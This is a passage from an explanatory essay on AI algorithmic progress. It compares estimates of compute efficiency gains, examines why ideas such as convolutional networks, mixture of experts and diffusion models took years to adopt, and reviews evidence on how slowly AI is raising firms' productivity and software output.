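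The rate of progress also depends on the level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from a single fit that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on the first guess on ImageNet, roughly AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88%, near the best result at the time, halved every 0.67 months.

### Better text or better models

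Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training text, because both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. Beren Millidge, who works in the field, argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers used to train on almost uncurated web pages. By 2025 they were adding large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the abilities they wanted, and paying experts to write more. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

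Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison isn't controlled, because Qwen3's training data is larger as well as better. He proposed a cleaner test that would train old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute.

An experiment from September 2026 combined training recipes published between 2019 (GPT-2) and 2025 (the open model OLMo-2) with public text collections from the same years. Training compute ranged from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better text gave a 12.0-fold gain, while better recipes over the same period gave a 3.7-fold gain.

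Multiplied together, the two gains would be 44-fold. But changing both the text and the recipe from the 2019 to the 2025 version gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. So the gains overlap here too, even though the researchers found little interaction between text and recipe in the test scores.

This result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' emphasis on two ideas, because the experiment didn't measure the effect of either one. The 2019 recipe already used a transformer, and the researchers searched for the best balance of model size and amount of text for every combination instead of following the 2020 rule. The remaining model changes were mostly changes to components, of the kind that also brought small gains in the ablations.

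The researchers warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly helped by making larger runs possible. As models, inputs and clusters of chips grow, gradients explode, memory runs out and training becomes impractically slow. Much of the research on models has gone into removing these obstacles, which hardly arise at $10^{19}$ FLOP. Small models may also benefit more from carefully filtered text, because they have less capacity to waste on poor material. The benchmarks also favoured some kinds of text. Training on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, gave worse results than training on the older web pages it was meant to improve on, probably because little of that material helps with simple multiple-choice questions in English.

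### GPT-2's performance for $73

A single well-documented case gives a rough check on these numbers. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. By early 2026, nanochat, a small open project, could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the 600 might break down:

| Source | Factor |
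|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of particular chips and set-ups | 2.5 |
| Better text | 8 |

Only the total was observed. Byrnes took the hardware factor from Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, then chose plausible values for the other factors so that the product of them all matched the total. The breakdown doesn't confirm that text mattered more than algorithms, but it shows that costs can fall dramatically without a major invention. Excluding the hardware and chip-specific savings leaves a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

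Byrnes also criticises some higher estimates for counting the same gain twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut training from 60% of the chips' peak speed to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. One could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips would count it twice. He suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year includes something like this double counting.

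### Estimates of tenfold a year and more

Comparing finished models on benchmarks gives much faster rates. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, guessed that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute with which anyone had reached each level of capability. The median trend was a 16-fold fall a year, and a weighted average across levels was 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

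| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 experiment with recipes and text | 1.6-fold | Public methods and text of 2019–2025, in small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Named innovations in pretraining, extrapolated along growing budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Pretraining loss, including better text |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | All training, including post-training and better text |
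| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a capability that someone has already reached |

The last two rows include reasoning training, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is another tenfold gain. They also reflect data aimed at particular tasks, which may raise benchmark scores more than general usefulness. Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can distil a small model from a larger one, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast rates.

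The fast estimates are also fragile because they rest on small samples. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain becomes $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold. This figure is implausible, but more reasonable estimates are also fitted to only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a very wide range of estimates and too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

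Ho doubts his own guess of tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, which is hard to believe when the two designs are so similar. He thinks better text and scale-dependent gains both help to explain the measured rates, but isn't sure they fully account for them. Models also improved in the year before he wrote, when training compute had hardly grown, so growing budgets can't explain that improvement. Better data seems a more likely cause.

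Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates, and finds some support for them in the similar rates at which the costs of training and running a model of fixed quality fall. Byrnes thinks this similarity is a coincidence. In his view, running costs fall mainly because small models learn from ever better large ones, which is little evidence of how efficiently anyone could train a model from scratch.

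No method estimates the yearly rate of algorithmic progress to better than a factor of several, but the evidence supports a rough ranking of what contributed to pretraining up to 2023. Bigger budgets probably contributed more than better methods. Among the methods, the transformer contributed by far the most, followed by the 2022 scaling rule. Mixtures of experts and new optimisers saved comparatively little compute. Better training text, which is not one of the seven ideas, may have contributed more than every change to the transformer since 2019. The ranking is much less certain after 2023, because developers publish little about the compute or data they use in post-training.

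## Why the ideas waited

The seven ideas were delayed for different reasons. Convolutional networks needed faster computers and more labelled photographs than anyone had in 1989, while learning from human preferences needed a language model good enough to be worth training that way. The table also includes image-generating diffusion models as a comparison from outside language.

| Idea | First publication | Decisive result | Routine use | What was missing |
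|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2013–14 | Computing power, then labelled photographs |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020 (GPT-3) | By 2020 | Much larger training runs |
| Rule for dividing compute between model size and text | 2020 | 2022 (Chinchilla) | 2023 | Well-tuned small experiments, or larger ones |
| Orthogonalised updates (Muon) | 2015 | None | 2025–26 | A fast, simple version |
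| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 (language and translation records) | 2024–25 | A router that skips most experts, then stable training and suitable chips and software |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2022 (InstructGPT) | 2023 | A capable language model |
| Learning to reason from checked answers | 2022 | 2024 (o1) | 2025 | A stronger base model |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | A simpler training objective, then cheaper generation |

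### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon$$

$a_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the picture is left. The network predicts the noise in the noisy picture, and its loss is the squared error. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, $a_t$ is 0.25 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is then about −0.47. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, solving the equation for $x_0$ gives a brightness of 0.63, which is roughly right.

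To create a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a small part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. A single large step would work badly because the network can only produce a blurry average of the pictures it was trained on when it starts from pure noise.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in 2015, using mathematics from the physics of systems that drift towards disorder, but their pictures were not competitive. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training objective to the noise prediction above, used a better network, and produced pictures about as good as those of the best rival methods. In 2022 Stable Diffusion generated pictures with much less computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture, with about 16,000 numbers instead of nearly 800,000. The research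 lag was therefore five years and the adoption lag was two.

### Missing data

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, suggested in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that breakthroughs in AI may mostly wait for data. He gave six examples, with the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time:

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
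| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The arithmetic is right, but Wissner-Gross dates algorithms and datasets differently. He usually dates an algorithm from a distant ancestor, while a dataset can count as new because of a recent update. Watson's text is one year old by this count, although one of its sources, Wikipedia, dates from 2001. It would be at least as defensible to date that text from 2001, GoogLeNet's method from AlexNet, and the Atari player's from the 2013 paper that combined its learning rule with a deep network. The average age would then be 10.8 years for the algorithms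 and 4.2 years for the datasets, and the ratio between them would fall from nearly 7 to 2.6.

The choice of breakthroughs also favours datasets that were new at the time. The collection of Atari games was the test, so nobody could have succeeded at it before the collection existed, and researchers tend to lose interest in a test after some years. Wissner-Gross gives no dates for hardware, although Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess.

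Missing data partly explains the wait for AlexNet, which came three years after ImageNet, and the slow start of mixtures of experts. But OpenAI paid contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT once it had a suitable model. Diffusion is a clearer counterexample, because both the 2015 and the 2020 papers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset from 2009. People often create a dataset when they expect a method to use it well, so a missing dataset can be a result of low interest as well as a cause.

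Wissner-Gross also thought that, with the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised examinations within a few years. Language models later passed many such examinations, but they used the transformer, which nobody had published when he wrote, and far more training compute than anyone used then.

### Hardware and software

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available machines and programming tools, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Ordinary processors pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which makes them slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Most specialised AI machines of the 1980s were designed for logic programming. The field's favourite languages, LISP and Prolog, also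 suited logic, and good software for neural networks appeared only in the 2000s. By then researchers had begun to train networks on GPUs. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google system used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, while a 2013 system did the same task with a small number of GPUs.

A rough calculation supports Hooker's explanation for most of the wait. AlexNet trained for five to six days. If computers of a given price double in speed every two years, the same training would have taken about a month in 2007, two years in 1998 and more than 40 years in 1989. Nobody could have produced AlexNet's result in 1989, even with complete faith in the idea. By 2007, though, a month of computing was no great obstacle, and Hooker cites work on training neural networks with GPUs from as early as 2004. The field still lacked ImageNet, fast convolution code and someone willing to try.

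Hardware also helped the transformer and Muon, which both run well on GPUs, and held back mixtures of experts. But it explains little of the delay in finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training text, because the teams that studied this in 2020 and 2022 had similar tools.

The hardware lottery may still be holding back some ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, which are built for matrix multiplication. A new generation of chips takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers build for methods that already have customers. It is hard to say whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are difficult to test. It is also unclear what it means for an idea to be better regardless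 of hardware, since a method that gets good results on cheap chips has a real advantage over one that needs a chip nobody makes.

### Gains that small tests miss

Another possible reason for a wait is that an idea looks useless in a small experiment. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classify the transformer, mixtures of experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) as innovations whose main benefits require a lot of compute. They expect layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention to help at any scale. To check this, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without most of these methods and estimated the compute-equivalent gains:

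| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute. A team that tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would probably have abandoned it.

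This evidence is thin, however. The two models differ only about twofold in size, and neither of the supposedly scale-dependent methods shows a gain above 1 in either model. The gains that should have been independent of scale fell, and the combined gain nearly halved. Some of the results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline. By the paper's definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96.

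Multi-query attention is also a doubtful example of a hidden benefit. Sanderson and colleagues note that the original 2019 paper measured a twelvefold speedup in generating text, from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8. The benefit was already clear in a small model, but few developers needed it because no company yet had millions of people using a large language model.

Josephson, who worked on the same study, concludes that the largest advances in the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson disputes how much this matters in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a shrinking share of a laboratory's compute. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now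 run fewer experiments near that size. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Josephson replies that an experiment on a few hundred of today's GPUs, though modest for a leading laboratory, uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago, and may be large enough to show which methods benefit from scale.

Extrapolation seems to work for some kinds of idea and not for others. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM even in very small models, so a careful researcher could have guessed that it would keep growing in larger ones. Weak models gained little or nothing from chain-of-thought prompting or reinforcement learning on hard problems, so for ideas like these there is no trend to extrapolate until a sufficiently good model exists.

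### The compute needed to invent something

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, approached the question from the other side. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper took. Some of them appear in the cases above:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) |
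|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Chinchilla's scaling rule | 2022 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these nine spread a calculation over many chips without changing its result, so a few steps are enough to test them, though the test may need thousands of chips. Barnett also estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 if no project could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if no project could have used more than eight H100s (a GPU that NVIDIA introduced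 in 2022).

It takes far less compute to invent a method than to get the full benefit from it. The transformer is the best example. Vaswani and colleagues developed it on eight GPUs with a combined theoretical speed less than a tenth of a single H100's. Training GPT-3, which showed what the design could do, took nearly 8,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the 2017 paper. Josephson is right that the largest gain needed scale, but the transformer is a counterexample to the claim that such advances need a lot of compute to develop.

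Barnett's estimates also leave out much of the compute needed to find out whether an idea works, including failed experiments, the earlier research a paper builds on, and most later tests at larger scale. The figure for Chinchilla's rule can't include the training of Chinchilla itself, which took more than five times as much compute as the figure. Counting innovations also gives a small change in normalisation the same weight as the transformer, so a cap that allowed half of the innovations might have allowed much more or much less than half of the progress.

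Research is also becoming more expensive. Barnett found that the compute used in the experiments behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used negligible compute, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. If this reflects what researchers need, and not just what they can afford, it may take longer to test ideas from outside the big laboratories convincingly.

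### Near and distant ancestors

Perhaps the long waits are partly an illusion, created by looking too far back for the origin. The decisive version of an idea often came within a year of something very similar:

| Close precursor | Decisive version | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cireşan's convolutional networks on GPUs, 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 | About a year |
| Highway networks, May 2015 | ResNet, December 2015 | 7 months |
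| Attention without recurrence for comparing two sentences, June 2016 | Transformer, June 2017 | 12 months |
| Scratchpads, November 2021 | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 2 months |
| An earlier attention method that saved memory, December 2021 | FlashAttention, May 2022 | Under 6 months |

Highway networks already let information skip layers, but they used trained gates like those in an LSTM to control how much got through. ResNet dropped the gates and added the input back directly. Other decisive versions were simpler too. Chain-of-thought prompting replaced the special training that scratchpads needed with a few examples in the prompt, and Ho and colleagues simplified the training objective for diffusion models. On this view, researchers were still working on the inventions during the decades of delay, and developers adopted each one soon after somebody found a version that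 was easy to use.

This objection has a lot of force, especially for residual connections and written reasoning. But a short gap to the closest precursor is weak evidence that an idea didn't wait. Thousands of machine learning papers come out every year, so nearly any breakthrough will closely resemble something from the previous twelve months, even if its main idea is decades old. Cireşan's networks came a year before AlexNet but 22 years after LeCun's.

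More effort on convolutional networks in 1989 would probably not have achieved much, because computers were too slow. A determined team working on orthogonalised updates in 2015 might well have found something like Muon within a year or two, since the method needs no special hardware or data. The wait for Muon was therefore more avoidable than the wait for AlexNet, although it was less than half as long.

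### Papers that led nowhere

All these cases are successes. In the 1990s, convolutional networks were one unfashionable method among many, and most of the others are still obscure. It seems obvious now that more researchers should have backed convolutional networks, but researchers then couldn't have known about AlexNet. Capsule networks may work well once the right chip exists, or they may be a dead end, and we can't tell which by looking only at ideas that succeeded.

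*Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025) tracked about 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2022, most of them from computer science conferences, to see which ones led to patents or public software. In AI, only 4% of papers reached patents and 18% reached software repositories. The papers that reached repositories received 42% of the field's academic citations, so practical use and academic attention tend to go together. But a paper that reached a repository may have had no effect on what the best systems can do, so the share that led to a jump in capability must be far smaller than 18%.

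The study also estimated that papers took 10 to 15 years to reach patents, but only about 5 years to reach repositories in computer vision and language processing. Five years is close to several of the research lags in the cases here, though reaching a repository is much easier than producing a decisive result. Papers that combined less conventional knowledge were more likely to reach repositories, while more conventional ones were more likely to reach patents. This doesn't suggest that programmers generally ignore unusual ideas.

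### Are the waits getting shorter?

In the opening table, the two ideas from before 2000 have research lags of 23 and 26 years, and none of the later ones has a lag above five. Recent ideas can't yet have long lags, so this difference doesn't by itself show that the field has become much faster. Suppose that, in every year, half of the ideas that eventually succeed take 2 years and the other half take 20. For ideas from 1990, we would see both kinds and calculate an average lag of 11 years. For ideas from 2018, we would so far have seen only the quick ones, and the average would be 2. The average would be lower only because the slow ideas from 2018 hadn't succeeded yet.

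The evidence that research lags are getting shorter is weak. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* uses survival analysis, a statistical method that accounts for waits that haven't ended yet, and still finds long delays. It also finds that publishing code with papers is becoming normal, which should help others try new ideas sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that scientists have taken up each new generation of language models faster than the last. But it measured how quickly people start using a finished model, which is much easier than turning an idea into one. AI developers do seem to have adopted reasoning and preference training quickly, but they took longer to adopt Muon and mixtures of experts.

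AI systems that do research could shorten the waits by reading neglected papers, fixing their weaknesses and running many more experiments. How much this would help depends on whether extra research effort can make up for limited compute. Forethought discusses a standard economic formula for this:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research effort, and all three are 1 today. The parameter $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited research effort can't raise the pace above $2^{-1/\rho}$. With $\rho = -0.4$, an estimate from American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times today's pace. With $\rho = -0.2$ it is 32 times, and at $\rho = 0$ there is no limit.

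Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same chips, and that the economic estimates account for adding workers but not for making them smarter or faster. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show what the right figure is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, which nobody knows.

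The newness of an idea might also delay its effects. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's models know the transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the original paper. A method newly invented by an AI system would have no such literature, and current models learn poorly from a few examples. The system might therefore use its own method less well than older ones until it had produced enough training material about it. Forethought expects this to slow automated research without stopping it. It considers scale-dependent methods a more serious problem. If holding training compute constant would halve the speed of algorithmic progress, that alone could plausibly prevent research from accelerating without more hardware.

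Automated research would probably have helped most with an idea like Muon, where the obstacles were a clumsy algorithm and too few careful tests. It could have done much less for convolutional networks in 1989, when even a perfect design would have needed decades of computing time.

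## From capable models to economic effects

Even after an idea works, it usually takes time to raise firms' output. Suppose an office report takes ten hours: three to gather facts, four to write and three to check. A language model cuts the writing to one hour, but its mistakes add an hour of checking. The report now takes eight hours, so the office can produce 25% more reports, although the writing is four times as fast. The gain also requires trained staff and enough demand for the extra reports.

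### Electric motors in old factories

Economists in the late 1980s could not explain why productivity had grown so slowly despite microelectronics. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) pointed out that electricity had been just as slow. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

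In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. David found that the spread of these motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

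*Computer and Dynamo*, David's longer version of the argument, stresses that such transitions depend heavily on earlier choices and circumstances. The forty years that electricity took are therefore not a forecast for AI, which most offices can use without new buildings. Electricity also succeeded in the end, and a slow start alone doesn't show that a technology will succeed later.

### Investment that the statistics miss

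National statistics count a new machine as investment, but they mostly leave out the time staff spend redesigning their work and learning new methods. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission distorts measured productivity.

For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the work around AI. The 20 units they would have made are the firm's investment in the reorganisation. In year 4 they return to production, and the firm makes 115 units. If a normal yearly return on the investment, including depreciation, is 25%, then 5 of the 15 extra units are that return and the other 10 are a true gain in productivity.

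| Year | Goods made | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

The official figures would show a 10% fall and then a 28% jump, although productivity really rose by 10%. On a graph, measured productivity would dip and then climb, roughly like a J.

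Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, for computer hardware and software in the United States, the true level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official one. In the 2018 version of the paper, they also looked at AI and found effects that were "small but growing", but that was before GPT-3. The J-curve also makes disappointing figures hard to interpret, because productivity can dip whether a firm is building something valuable or wasting its workers' time.

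### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), separates the invention of methods from the development of products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Faster progress in methods doesn't necessarily speed up diffusion, because institutions and regulators move at their own pace. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also think benchmarks are a poor guide to economic effects, since passing a professional exam is very different from doing the job.

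ChatGPT's rapid growth looks like a counterexample, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that user counts overstate adoption. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its release, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

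Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers seldom keep paying more for something they hardly use. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. But revenue measures what customers spend, which may be more or less than what they gain.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different step in the argument. It argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still be of a new kind. That seems right, but it does little to challenge the claim about timing.

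### How many firms use AI

The best American series on firms' use of AI comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks. The early figures below come from Fortune (2024), the mid-2025 figure from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the latest from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Period | Share of firms using AI | Use that the survey asked about |
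|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | Producing goods or services |
| Mid-2025 | about 9% | Producing goods or services |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | Any business function |

The apparent doubling after mid-2025 is partly due to a change in the survey. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened the question, so a firm that used AI only for its accounts or advertising could now answer yes. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that even under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

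These figures also give a three-person bakery the same weight as a bank with 50,000 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms had 32% of the workers. In another survey that Allen cites, about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many people use AI at firms that don't report using it.

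Programmers have adopted AI much more quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

### More use, but no more firms reporting profits

Low adoption can't explain weak results at firms that use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that 1,719 people answered in May and June.

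| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations scaling up AI agents | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organisations scaling up AI agents | about 22% | 22% |
| Respondents attributing any operating profit to AI | about 37% | 37% |
| Respondents attributing at least 5% of it to AI, and calling the effect significant | about 6% | 6% |

(Large organisations here have revenue of at least $1 billion. An agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself. IT Brief Australia gives 39% for the profit question in the previous survey, which makes little difference.)

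Smaller organisations seem to have been slow to take up AI, but uptake rose quickly among the large ones while the overall share reporting profit gains from AI stayed flat. There could still have been some progress, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 4% of profits would count the same in both years. But the number with large gains didn't rise either. Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

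One explanation is that firms, like David's factories, haven't reorganised. Nearly three quarters of the organisations with large gains had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. But the first group had only 92 respondents, and successful firms may have more money and better managers for redesigning work. People may also overestimate their own productivity. We can't tell from the survey whether the profits are late or the benefits are small.

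### From code to releases

Software is a good place to look for the missing gains because developers leave a record of every stage of their work. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared the changes in their output.

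| Increase 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work unsupervised added another 34% to commits. Adding up the three generations of tools gives the study's headline figures, a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. The releases figure excludes unsupervised agents, which can't publish releases themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the increase in commits without those agents, about 145%.

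Randomised trials give the autocomplete estimate some support. Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that developers with an early version completed 26% more tasks. But the fall from commits to releases may be somewhat exaggerated. The study that measured this fall averages each person's percentage change, and less active developers had the largest increases. It could measure releases only for people who had already published some, who may well be more active than the rest. The gain in releases also varied a lot, from 29% with Anthropic's Claude Code to almost nothing with two other agents.

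Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of formula that Forethought applies to compute and research effort, but here the inputs are code and the human work of reviewing and assembling it. Their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 corresponds to $\rho = -3$. If both inputs matter equally at the start and only the amount of code grows, by a factor $A$, output rises by a factor of

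$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right]^{-1/3}$$

Twice as much code raises output by 21%, three times as much by 24%, and an unlimited amount by only 26%. After the first doubling, nearly all the potential for further gains is in the human part of the work.

Another bottleneck comes after release. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after their release hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Some new software never reaches a marketplace. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a product or feature because they could build it themselves.

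### One company's attempt to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so conditions for using them were unusually good.

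Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually as use accumulated. Two other statistical methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, neither significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate gains that grow with use.

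Human review did not keep up with the company's total number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but the rate of undone changes wouldn't reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

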